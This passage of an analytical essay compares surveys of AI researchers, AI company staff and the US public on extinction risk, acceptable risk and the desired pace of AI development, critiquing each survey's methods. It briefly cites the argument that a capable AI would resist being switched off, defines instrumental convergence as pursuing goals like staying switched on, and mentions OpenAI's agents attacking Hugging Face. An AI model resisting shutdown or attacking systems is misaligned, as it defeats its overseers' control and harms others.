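| Cybernews, October 2026 | None reported | Slower development of frontier AI | 39.2% |
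| Cybernews, October 2026 | None reported | A temporary pause in frontier AI | 15.7% |

The two Cybernews rows are comparable because the same people chose between the answers. Two and a half times as many chose slowing down as chose pausing. But some people who chose "slow down" might also have accepted a pause, so the share who would accept one could be higher than the 15.7% who preferred it. The two AAAI rows also come from a single survey, but one is about priorities and the other about a halt, so the difference between 77% and 30% doesn't measure how much a condition changes support.

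The ESPAI and Cybernews rows on slower progress are roughly comparable, although they cover different systems and were almost two years apart. The row from O'Donovan and colleagues isn't comparable to either, because people content with the current speed could have disagreed with the statement.

Schuett and colleagues described a pause that begins only once someone finds a danger, whereas under AAAI's halt, research stops until someone shows that AGI is controllable. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to stop in the first case and on those who want to continue in the second. But the surveys also differed in scope. Schuett and colleagues asked a few dozen safety and governance specialists about individual companies, while AAAI asked a much broader group about a whole field of research. AAAI's respondents might have supported a pause after a dangerous discovery just as strongly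 as the specialists did.

To isolate the effect of the condition, a pollster would have to randomly split one group of researchers. The pollster could ask one half whether developers should pause if tests find a named danger, and the other half whether developers should stop until tests rule that danger out. Grace and colleagues already randomize question wording in ESPAI, so they could add this experiment to a future round.

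## Do safety researchers, academics and company staff want different things?

AI safety researchers seem to want AGI later than other AI researchers do, but the most direct comparison includes only about seven safety researchers. In the same data, the views of academics and people who work on AI in industry don't clearly differ, and opinions vary within each group. Staff at the companies building the most capable systems have mostly expressed their views in an open letter, interviews and resignation statements, which don't show how many of the staff share those views.

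### Field's survey

Field asked safety researchers, academics and industry staff the same questions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, through which Field ran the survey, so they may differ from safety researchers elsewhere.

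Field classes 66.3% of respondents as academics, 16.3% as industry staff, 9.3% as safety researchers and 8.1% as something else. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so about 25 of the 111 respondents apparently did not state their occupation. Every published average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight rated the statements.

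The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents chose one of four positions on when to build it: "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five people out of 14. Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

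Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took these from objections AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews by Vael Gates. The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
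| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The margin of error is about 0.9, so the gap is too large to put down to chance, even with so few people. Academics and industry staff differ by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of about 0.7.

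The fourth statement affects how to read the answers about timing. Safety researchers were more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, so when they say "not soon" they are probably asking for a delay. An academic who thinks AGI needs new ideas could give the same answer and be content with the current speed.

### Can people just switch it off?

Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, with an average rating of 3.4. Those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8. The usual argument against relying on an off switch is that a capable AI would have a reason to resist it, because it can't achieve its goals once shut down. Someone who rejects this argument would see little benefit in delaying AGI for more safety research, because they would expect the research to remove very little risk. But wanting AGI may also make people readier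 to believe that they could control it.

Field also reports that respondents' preferred timing correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risks, a link that can't be checked from ESPAI's published totals. But Field measured seriousness with a rating rather than a probability, and agreeing that risks are overstated doesn't mean dismissing them. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

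Field concludes from these correlations that experts hold one of two worldviews, either that AI is a controllable tool or that it is an uncontrollable agent. The data show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts form two separate groups. If half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and the rest had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation of the ratings would have been 2. The actual standard deviations ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, which means that many respondents must have given ratings near the middle.

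### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. The survey asked how well respondents knew four terms from that literature. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests), or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on). Safety researchers knew these terms better than academics and industry staff did, but knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts.

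The abstract of Field's paper exaggerates the gap by stating that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In fact, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew something about it. Some respondents may also know the idea but not its name, since about half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. It is also not unusual for experts to be unfamiliar with specialist terms. For example, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a tool from their own side of the field, or had only heard of them.

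Respondents who knew more AI safety terms were more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

A rival explanation is that people who already worry about AI choose to work on safety and learn the vocabulary there. Either explanation would account for these correlations, and the few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of the pattern. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence,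 which is plausible, multiplying the two gives a correlation of −0.2 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. This is almost the whole correlation Field found, and it would appear even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

The result for scalable oversight weakens in the same way. The 15% was probably three or four people out of 20 to 26. The seven safety researchers' average was too low for any of them to have agreed about the off switch. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, removing them raises the 15% to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41% but is based on fewer than 20 people.

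Field ran an experiment that could have separated the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three warned about dangerous technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Because the texts were assigned at random, respondents' earlier worries couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

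Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because only about 22 people read each text and a few minutes' reading may affect people's views less than months of study.

A simpler explanation for low concern than ignorance or self-selection is that academics and industry staff mostly doubted that existing methods can produce AGI. A person who holds that view can understand instrumental convergence and still see no urgent danger. A researcher could test how much each explanation matters by surveying doctoral students before they choose a speciality and again several years later.

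### What researchers worry about most

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues of University College London also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each. The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

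Similar fears may also appear in related categories: 4.0% wrote about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower because some answers will have been counted in more than one category.

These results are compatible with ESPAI's, in which about half of researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. People don't necessarily name the largest danger as their main worry. A smoker may accept that cigarettes are quite likely to kill him and still worry most about next month's rent, because it is due soon and he can do something about it. If the two samples represented the same population, at least 47% of researchers would give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance and name something else as their main worry.

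Extinction ranks low among researchers' worries, so most of them evidently don't rank dangers by expected deaths, or else the percentages they give in surveys have little influence on what they think about from day to day. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction even if they put its chance at only 1%.

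Company researchers had somewhat different worries from other researchers. They were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and they mentioned hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). O'Donovan and colleagues do not report any difference between sectors on existential risk.

Expectations about AGI mattered more. About half of respondents thought AGI inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's data, however, worried respondents tended to want delay. Both findings can be true, because 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a different main worry, and the ones who wanted speed may have been among them.

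Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard studied how AI scientists combine perceptions of risk and benefit, in a 2025 survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They sorted the 2,352 scientists into five profiles using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people who gave similar patterns of answers.

| Profile | Share of AI scientists |
|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% |
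| Ambiguous | 28.8% |
| Positive | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% |

The size of the ambivalent group suggests that AI researchers don't divide neatly into two opposed camps. The profiles don't show how fast researchers want AI to advance, since ambivalent researchers have reasons both for and against slowing down.

### The letter from company staff

These surveys reach few people at the leading AI companies, but more than a thousand of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control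 the systems. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), 1,386 people eventually signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter's signatories say that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down at once, although some headlines said they did. Infobae cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signatories don't want a pause but want to be able to carry one out if necessary, though he can hardly speak for all of them. People who want an immediate halt could sign this letter, as could people who like the current speed but want a way to stop in an emergency.

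The signatures don't show what share of staff agree, because nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and there was no way to sign against it. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, thought the request too weak, feared for their careers or simply been busy. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half (533) worked at Anthropic, compared with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's staff may be more concerned, but the letter may also have circulated more widely there, and it is easier to sign something that the chief executive has signed.

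The companies' involvement makes the signatures even harder to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company that expects regulation anyway might prefer a scheme that binds its competitors too.

Reporting from November 2026 suggests that staff disagree about what to do. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae, some researchers thought they could still work out how to control the newest unreleased models, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Some discussed keeping future models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that secrecy doesn't make a model safe. The sources were anonymous and chosen by reporters, so the reporting can't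 show which opinion is more common.

### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research has recorded interviews with current and former AI company staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, compares the leading companies to racers wearing blindfolds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

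The letter's signatories stated that no single company can risk stepping back from the race. Irving disagrees, and thinks companies exaggerate the problem of coordination and could slow down without waiting for their rivals.

The interviews don't show how common these views are. Palisade relied on its own contacts, and SMARTmania reports that Palisade found the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to sit for a video about it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 researchers at one company see a 10% chance of extinction, and 500 of the 1,000 at another do. An interviewer who asks worried friends for introductions could easily find twelve worried people at either company.

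Employees may also slant what they say in public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Pay might lead employees to play down the danger or exaggerate the power of their company's product.

Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, says that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the newest systems. But it might also be that people who were already worried joined early to work on safety and have since been promoted. Field's results have the same ambiguity.

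### Staying in a job they think dangerous

Some staff who expect a high risk stay because they think their work reduces it. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports Nanda saying that he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk, and that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems. His answer is also direct evidence that worry leads some people into safety work.

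He can stay without finding a 10% risk acceptable, because AI development would continue if he left. If his work lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, which is a strong reason to stay even if he would prefer the whole industry to stop. This argument fails if his work mainly helps his employer release stronger systems sooner, or makes a reckless company look careful. An employee isn't well placed to judge this impartially, since it's more comfortable to conclude that he should keep his job.

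Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after also working at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by TechSpot that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* says AI companies also carry on because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, and because they think people can't learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them. This last reason is also why Tom, the hypothetical researcher who puts the risk at 10%, doesn't want a general delay.

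Estimates of extinction risk don't reliably predict who leaves AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a poor safety culture. However, the blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes him as not especially worried about existential risk. People who decide that their work does more harm than good are more likely to leave, so a survey of current staff would tend to find people who believe that staying helps.

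## How does experts' tolerance compare with the public's?

Americans want slower AI progress than AI researchers do. They also see AI as more dangerous and expect less good from it, so they could want a slower pace even if they would accept as much risk as researchers would. No published survey appears to have asked both groups how high a probability of catastrophe they would accept.

### One questionnaire for experts and voters

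The strongest comparison comes from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the same questions to AI experts and registered US voters in October 2023. The questionnaire described 18 ways AI might harm society in the next decade or two, including monopolies, weaker privacy, terrorist attacks, a war between the United States and China, and human extinction. Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each harm was and how serious it would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They then chose one of four options for the pace of AI progress, from accelerating it to pausing it indefinitely.

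Gruetzemacher's team recruited experts by emailing 8,000 people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in the previous three years, offering them $50 for about ten minutes' work. Only 118 (1.5%) finished. The 396 voters came from an online panel and received $10 for a "Survey About Societal Issues". The team weighted the voters' answers to match the electorate in age, education, party and other characteristics. Weighting makes a sample less precise, and by the team's estimate of that loss, the 396 voters gave results about as precise as 141 randomly chosen voters would have.

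Voters rated the harms as both more likely and more serious than experts did. The two groups differed more on seriousness (a regression coefficient of 0.65) than on likelihood (0.31). If these coefficients are in log-odds, the usual unit for the kind of model the paper describes, a voter would typically give about 13% to a harm that an expert put at 10%. The likelihood gap was wider for the three existential harms: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI that takes over governments and rules against most people's wishes. The coefficient for these was 0.66, so on the same assumption a voter would typically give about 18% to a harm that an expert put at 10%.

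Experts and voters agreed that existential harms were less likely than other harms but more serious. Voters worried more than experts about misuse, such as terrorists building AI weapons. Voters' ratings of some dangers were also more closely linked than experts' were. For example, voters who thought a financial meltdown likely tended to think a collapse of civilisation likely too. They may expect one crisis to set off another, but the pattern would also appear if some voters moved every slider further than others did.

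A larger share of voters than experts wanted to slow or pause AI, while a larger share of experts wanted to maintain the current pace or accelerate. The paper's text gives a chi-squared statistic of 56.04 for this difference but no percentages. The statistic grows as the two groups' answers diverge, so it limits how large the gap can be. With 118 experts and 396 voters, the shares who wanted AI slowed or paused can't have differed by more than about 39 percentage points. That limit would be about 47 points if the team computed the statistic as though there were only 141 voters.

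Part of the gap may be due to the experts being mostly men rather than to their expertise. Of the 118 experts, 99 were men and 13 were women, whereas the voters were fairly evenly split. If women in the field were 20 points more likely than men to want AI slowed, support for slowing would be about 8 points higher in an expert group with equal numbers of each. The age difference probably narrowed the gap, because the experts were 32 on average and the voters 44, and recent polls find younger Americans more worried about AI than older ones.

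The pace question came right after the 18 dangers and was worded as what to do "about risks from advanced AI", with no mention of benefits. This probably raised support for slowing down among both experts and voters, so the difference between the two groups is more reliable than either group's level of support.

### How fast the public wants AI to advance

National polls give similar results. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted AI development slowed and 8% wanted it sped up. The table compares that poll with ESPAI's autumn 2023 round, and more recent polls of adults with the Cybernews poll of researchers.

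| Respondents | Date | Slower, or "too fast" | Current pace | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voters (Vox) | July 2023 | 72% | – | 8% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 34.7% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| US adults (Pew) | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| US adults (Reuters/Ipsos) | September 2026 | 55% | – | 13% |
| US adults (AP-NORC) | Published October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
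| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | 54.9%, including a temporary pause | 25.5% | At most 19.6% |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the Reuters/Ipsos figures from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the AP-NORC figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

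In 2023, AI researchers were about half as likely as voters to want slower progress. More than a third of researchers wanted faster progress, almost five times the share among voters. Few members of the public have wanted faster progress since then.

The questions in the table measure different opinions. Someone may think AI is developing too fast but still oppose slowing it down because China might take the lead, as President Trump has argued. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing, fewer than the 64% in the AP-NORC poll who said AI is developing too fast. But about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, which could also explain the lower figure.

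CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development slowed, but very few wanted it stopped. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Many Americans, then, hold a view similar to that of Maria, the hypothetical researcher who accepts the present risk but would like somewhat slower progress.

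The public wanted a slower pace before the alarming events of summer 2026. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 63% of respondents told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC figure eight months later was almost the same. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, so opinion may have shifted modestly between the two polls, but they show no sign of a sharp rise.

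Researchers may have since moved closer to the public. In a Cybernews poll, 54.9% of respondents wanted to slow down or pause, about the same as the 55% of adults who told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing down would be good. But the Cybernews poll was small, and a new round of ESPAI would be a much better test.

### Pauses and limits

Experts and the public seem further apart when asked about a pause with a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until safety is proven. In AAAI's survey, about 70% of researchers opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control the systems. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause and may have worded its questions in a way that favoured one, although nearly three-quarters of its respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development.

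The two groups may also have imagined pauses of very different lengths. To someone outside the field, "until safety is proven" could sound like the trials for a new medicine, which usually end within a few years. Researchers might expect the same pause to last for decades. Elena, the hypothetical researcher who supports a two-year delay but not an open-ended halt, would answer differently depending on which pause she had in mind. Differences in imagined length could also explain why so many adults supported a pause in one poll and so few wanted AI stopped in another.

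The public's priorities look similar to the experts'. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. In AAAI's survey, 77% of researchers prioritized an acceptable risk-benefit profile over the direct pursuit of AGI. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because leading other countries is a different goal from building AGI. Still, researchers' stronger preference for speed doesn't necessarily mean they care less about safety.

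None of these questions contains a probability, and no national pollster appears to have asked people for a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The only such limit from people polled outside the profession is a median of 1%, given by a handful of readers of an effective altruism forum, who are not typical of the public.

A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos comes nearest to measuring how the public sees the risk of extinction alongside AI's benefits. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. The 33% can't be compared with the roughly half of ESPAI's respondents who gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because "high" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.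 A respondent might call a 2% risk of a broken leg low and a 2% risk of extinction high, since so much more is at stake.

### What self-selection can do

A poll of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk gives much higher numbers than any of these surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the talk. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered a short poll both before and after.

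Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The question came from ESPAI, where researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5%, but Kestin and Soares changed it in two ways. They told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which rules out government intervention and should therefore raise the estimates. They also offered seven bands instead of asking for a number, and used the middle of each band to calculate averages. The audience's mean was 34 points above the researchers', and using midpoints can account for at most 10 of those points. The bands' labels may also have influenced some answers, since "roughly a coin flip" is an easy choice for someone who has no idea.

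A different question gives a cleaner measure of self-selection because three groups were asked it in the same words. The groups were asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in the 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

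If the audience came from a population with the same opinions as the voters, 93% agreement would require people who agreed to be about six times as likely to attend and answer as people who didn't. For a population with the undergraduates' opinions, the ratio would be about twenty. Some of the difference must be due to timing, since AI improved a great deal between the polls, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. But a public lecture with that title could easily attract people this selectively.

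Selection of the same strength would badly distort a survey of experts. If 30% of AI researchers wanted slower progress and they were six times as likely to reply as the rest, 72% of replies would favour slower progress, the same share as among US voters in 2023. A paid survey with a neutral invitation shouldn't attract people nearly so selectively. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the 1.5% of contacted experts who finished their survey may have been unusually concerned or unusually unconcerned. The true gap between experts and voters is wider than the measured one if these respondents were more concerned than other experts, and narrower if they were less concerned.

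The Harvard poll also suggests that people's estimates can change quickly. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points during the evening, and nobody's fell. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. If an hour's discussion can change estimates this much, the results of a national poll taken after a month of frightening news may partly reflect that news.

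### Why does the public want slower progress?

Tom, the hypothetical researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, opposes a two-year delay because he expects it to save 16 million lives but allow 40 million deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. Any one of three changes would make him support the delay, but only the third would make him less willing to accept risk. First, he could come to believe that the delay would cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.2, which would save 48 million lives. Second, he could decide that AI would save only 7 million lives a year, not 20 million, so the delay would allow 14 million deaths. Third, he could keep all his forecasts but come to regard a death caused by AI as three times as bad as a death that earlier AI would have prevented.

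Gruetzemacher and colleagues directly compared voters' and experts' estimates of the risk and found that voters' were higher. They say their data can't show which group is wrong. Experts may play down dangers that their own work could be causing, or voters may exaggerate the risk because it involves vivid subjects such as terrorism.

Fear of extinction can't fully explain why the public wants AI to slow down. If the ABC and AP-NORC polls both represent US adults, 64% think AI is developing too fast but only 33% see a high risk of extinction, so at least 31% think it is too fast without seeing a high risk of extinction. Many Americans presumably want a slower pace because of more ordinary dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. The pattern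 was reversed among researchers in 2024, when 51% gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance but only 34% wanted slower progress.

People who distrust AI companies would also estimate a higher risk, because a delay or a safety rule helps only if developers use it well. According to Vox, 82% of voters in the 2023 YouGov poll didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. Experts may trust them even less. When Gruetzemacher's team asked who should manage most of the risks, about 26% of voters chose the companies, compared with about 15% of experts. More than half of each group chose treaties and international organisations.

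Experts also expect more benefit from AI than the public does. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and surveyed AI experts separately. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the adults, and that 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the adults. But both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and feared that the government would regulate it too loosely.

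These answers don't measure expected benefits alone. An adult who doubts that AI will have a positive effect may expect few benefits, or may expect large benefits and even larger harms. Pew Research Center's questions about jobs have a similar problem. Pew found that 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs and 5% expected it to create more, while experts were more divided. Job losses are a harm, but they also mean that much of the benefit would go to someone else. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. The same trucks might make goods cheaper for everybody and provide well-paid work for an AI researcher.

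However, personal loss doesn't seem to be the public's only objection. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. Some people therefore think AI is good for them but not for society, and they could want slower progress even though they might lose something by it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favoured the remaining explanation, that the public is less willing to accept risk. Commenting on the 2023 YouGov poll, he wrote that ordinary people were more cautious about AI and more inclined to a precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He may be right, but the poll doesn't show it, because people who expect more harm and less benefit from AI than researchers do could want it slowed even if they were just as willing to accept risk.

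To test Clark's explanation, a pollster would have to fix the risk and the benefit in the question. The pollster could ask experts and members of the public to suppose that advanced AI would cure most cancers but had a certain chance of killing everyone, and then ask whether development should continue. Each person would be given a random chance, perhaps between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. A group's limit would be the chance at which half its members said no. Some people would still answer based on their own beliefs about the risk and benefit, but this question would measure willingness to accept risk much better than a question about pace does.

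Gruetzemacher's team has published its anonymised data, which could already be used to separate the first explanation from the other two. An analyst could compare experts with voters who gave extinction the same probability. If those voters still chose the indefinite pause more often, different estimates of extinction risk couldn't be the whole reason, although the analyst would also have to allow for the other 17 harms. The answers give lower limits on acceptable risk as well as upper ones, since a respondent who puts extinction at 5% and chooses to maintain the current rate apparently accepts a 5% chance of it within a decade or two. But the questionnaire has no questions about benefits. If a voter chose the pause at 5% and an expert didn't, the voter might be less willing to take risks, or might expect smaller benefits from AI.
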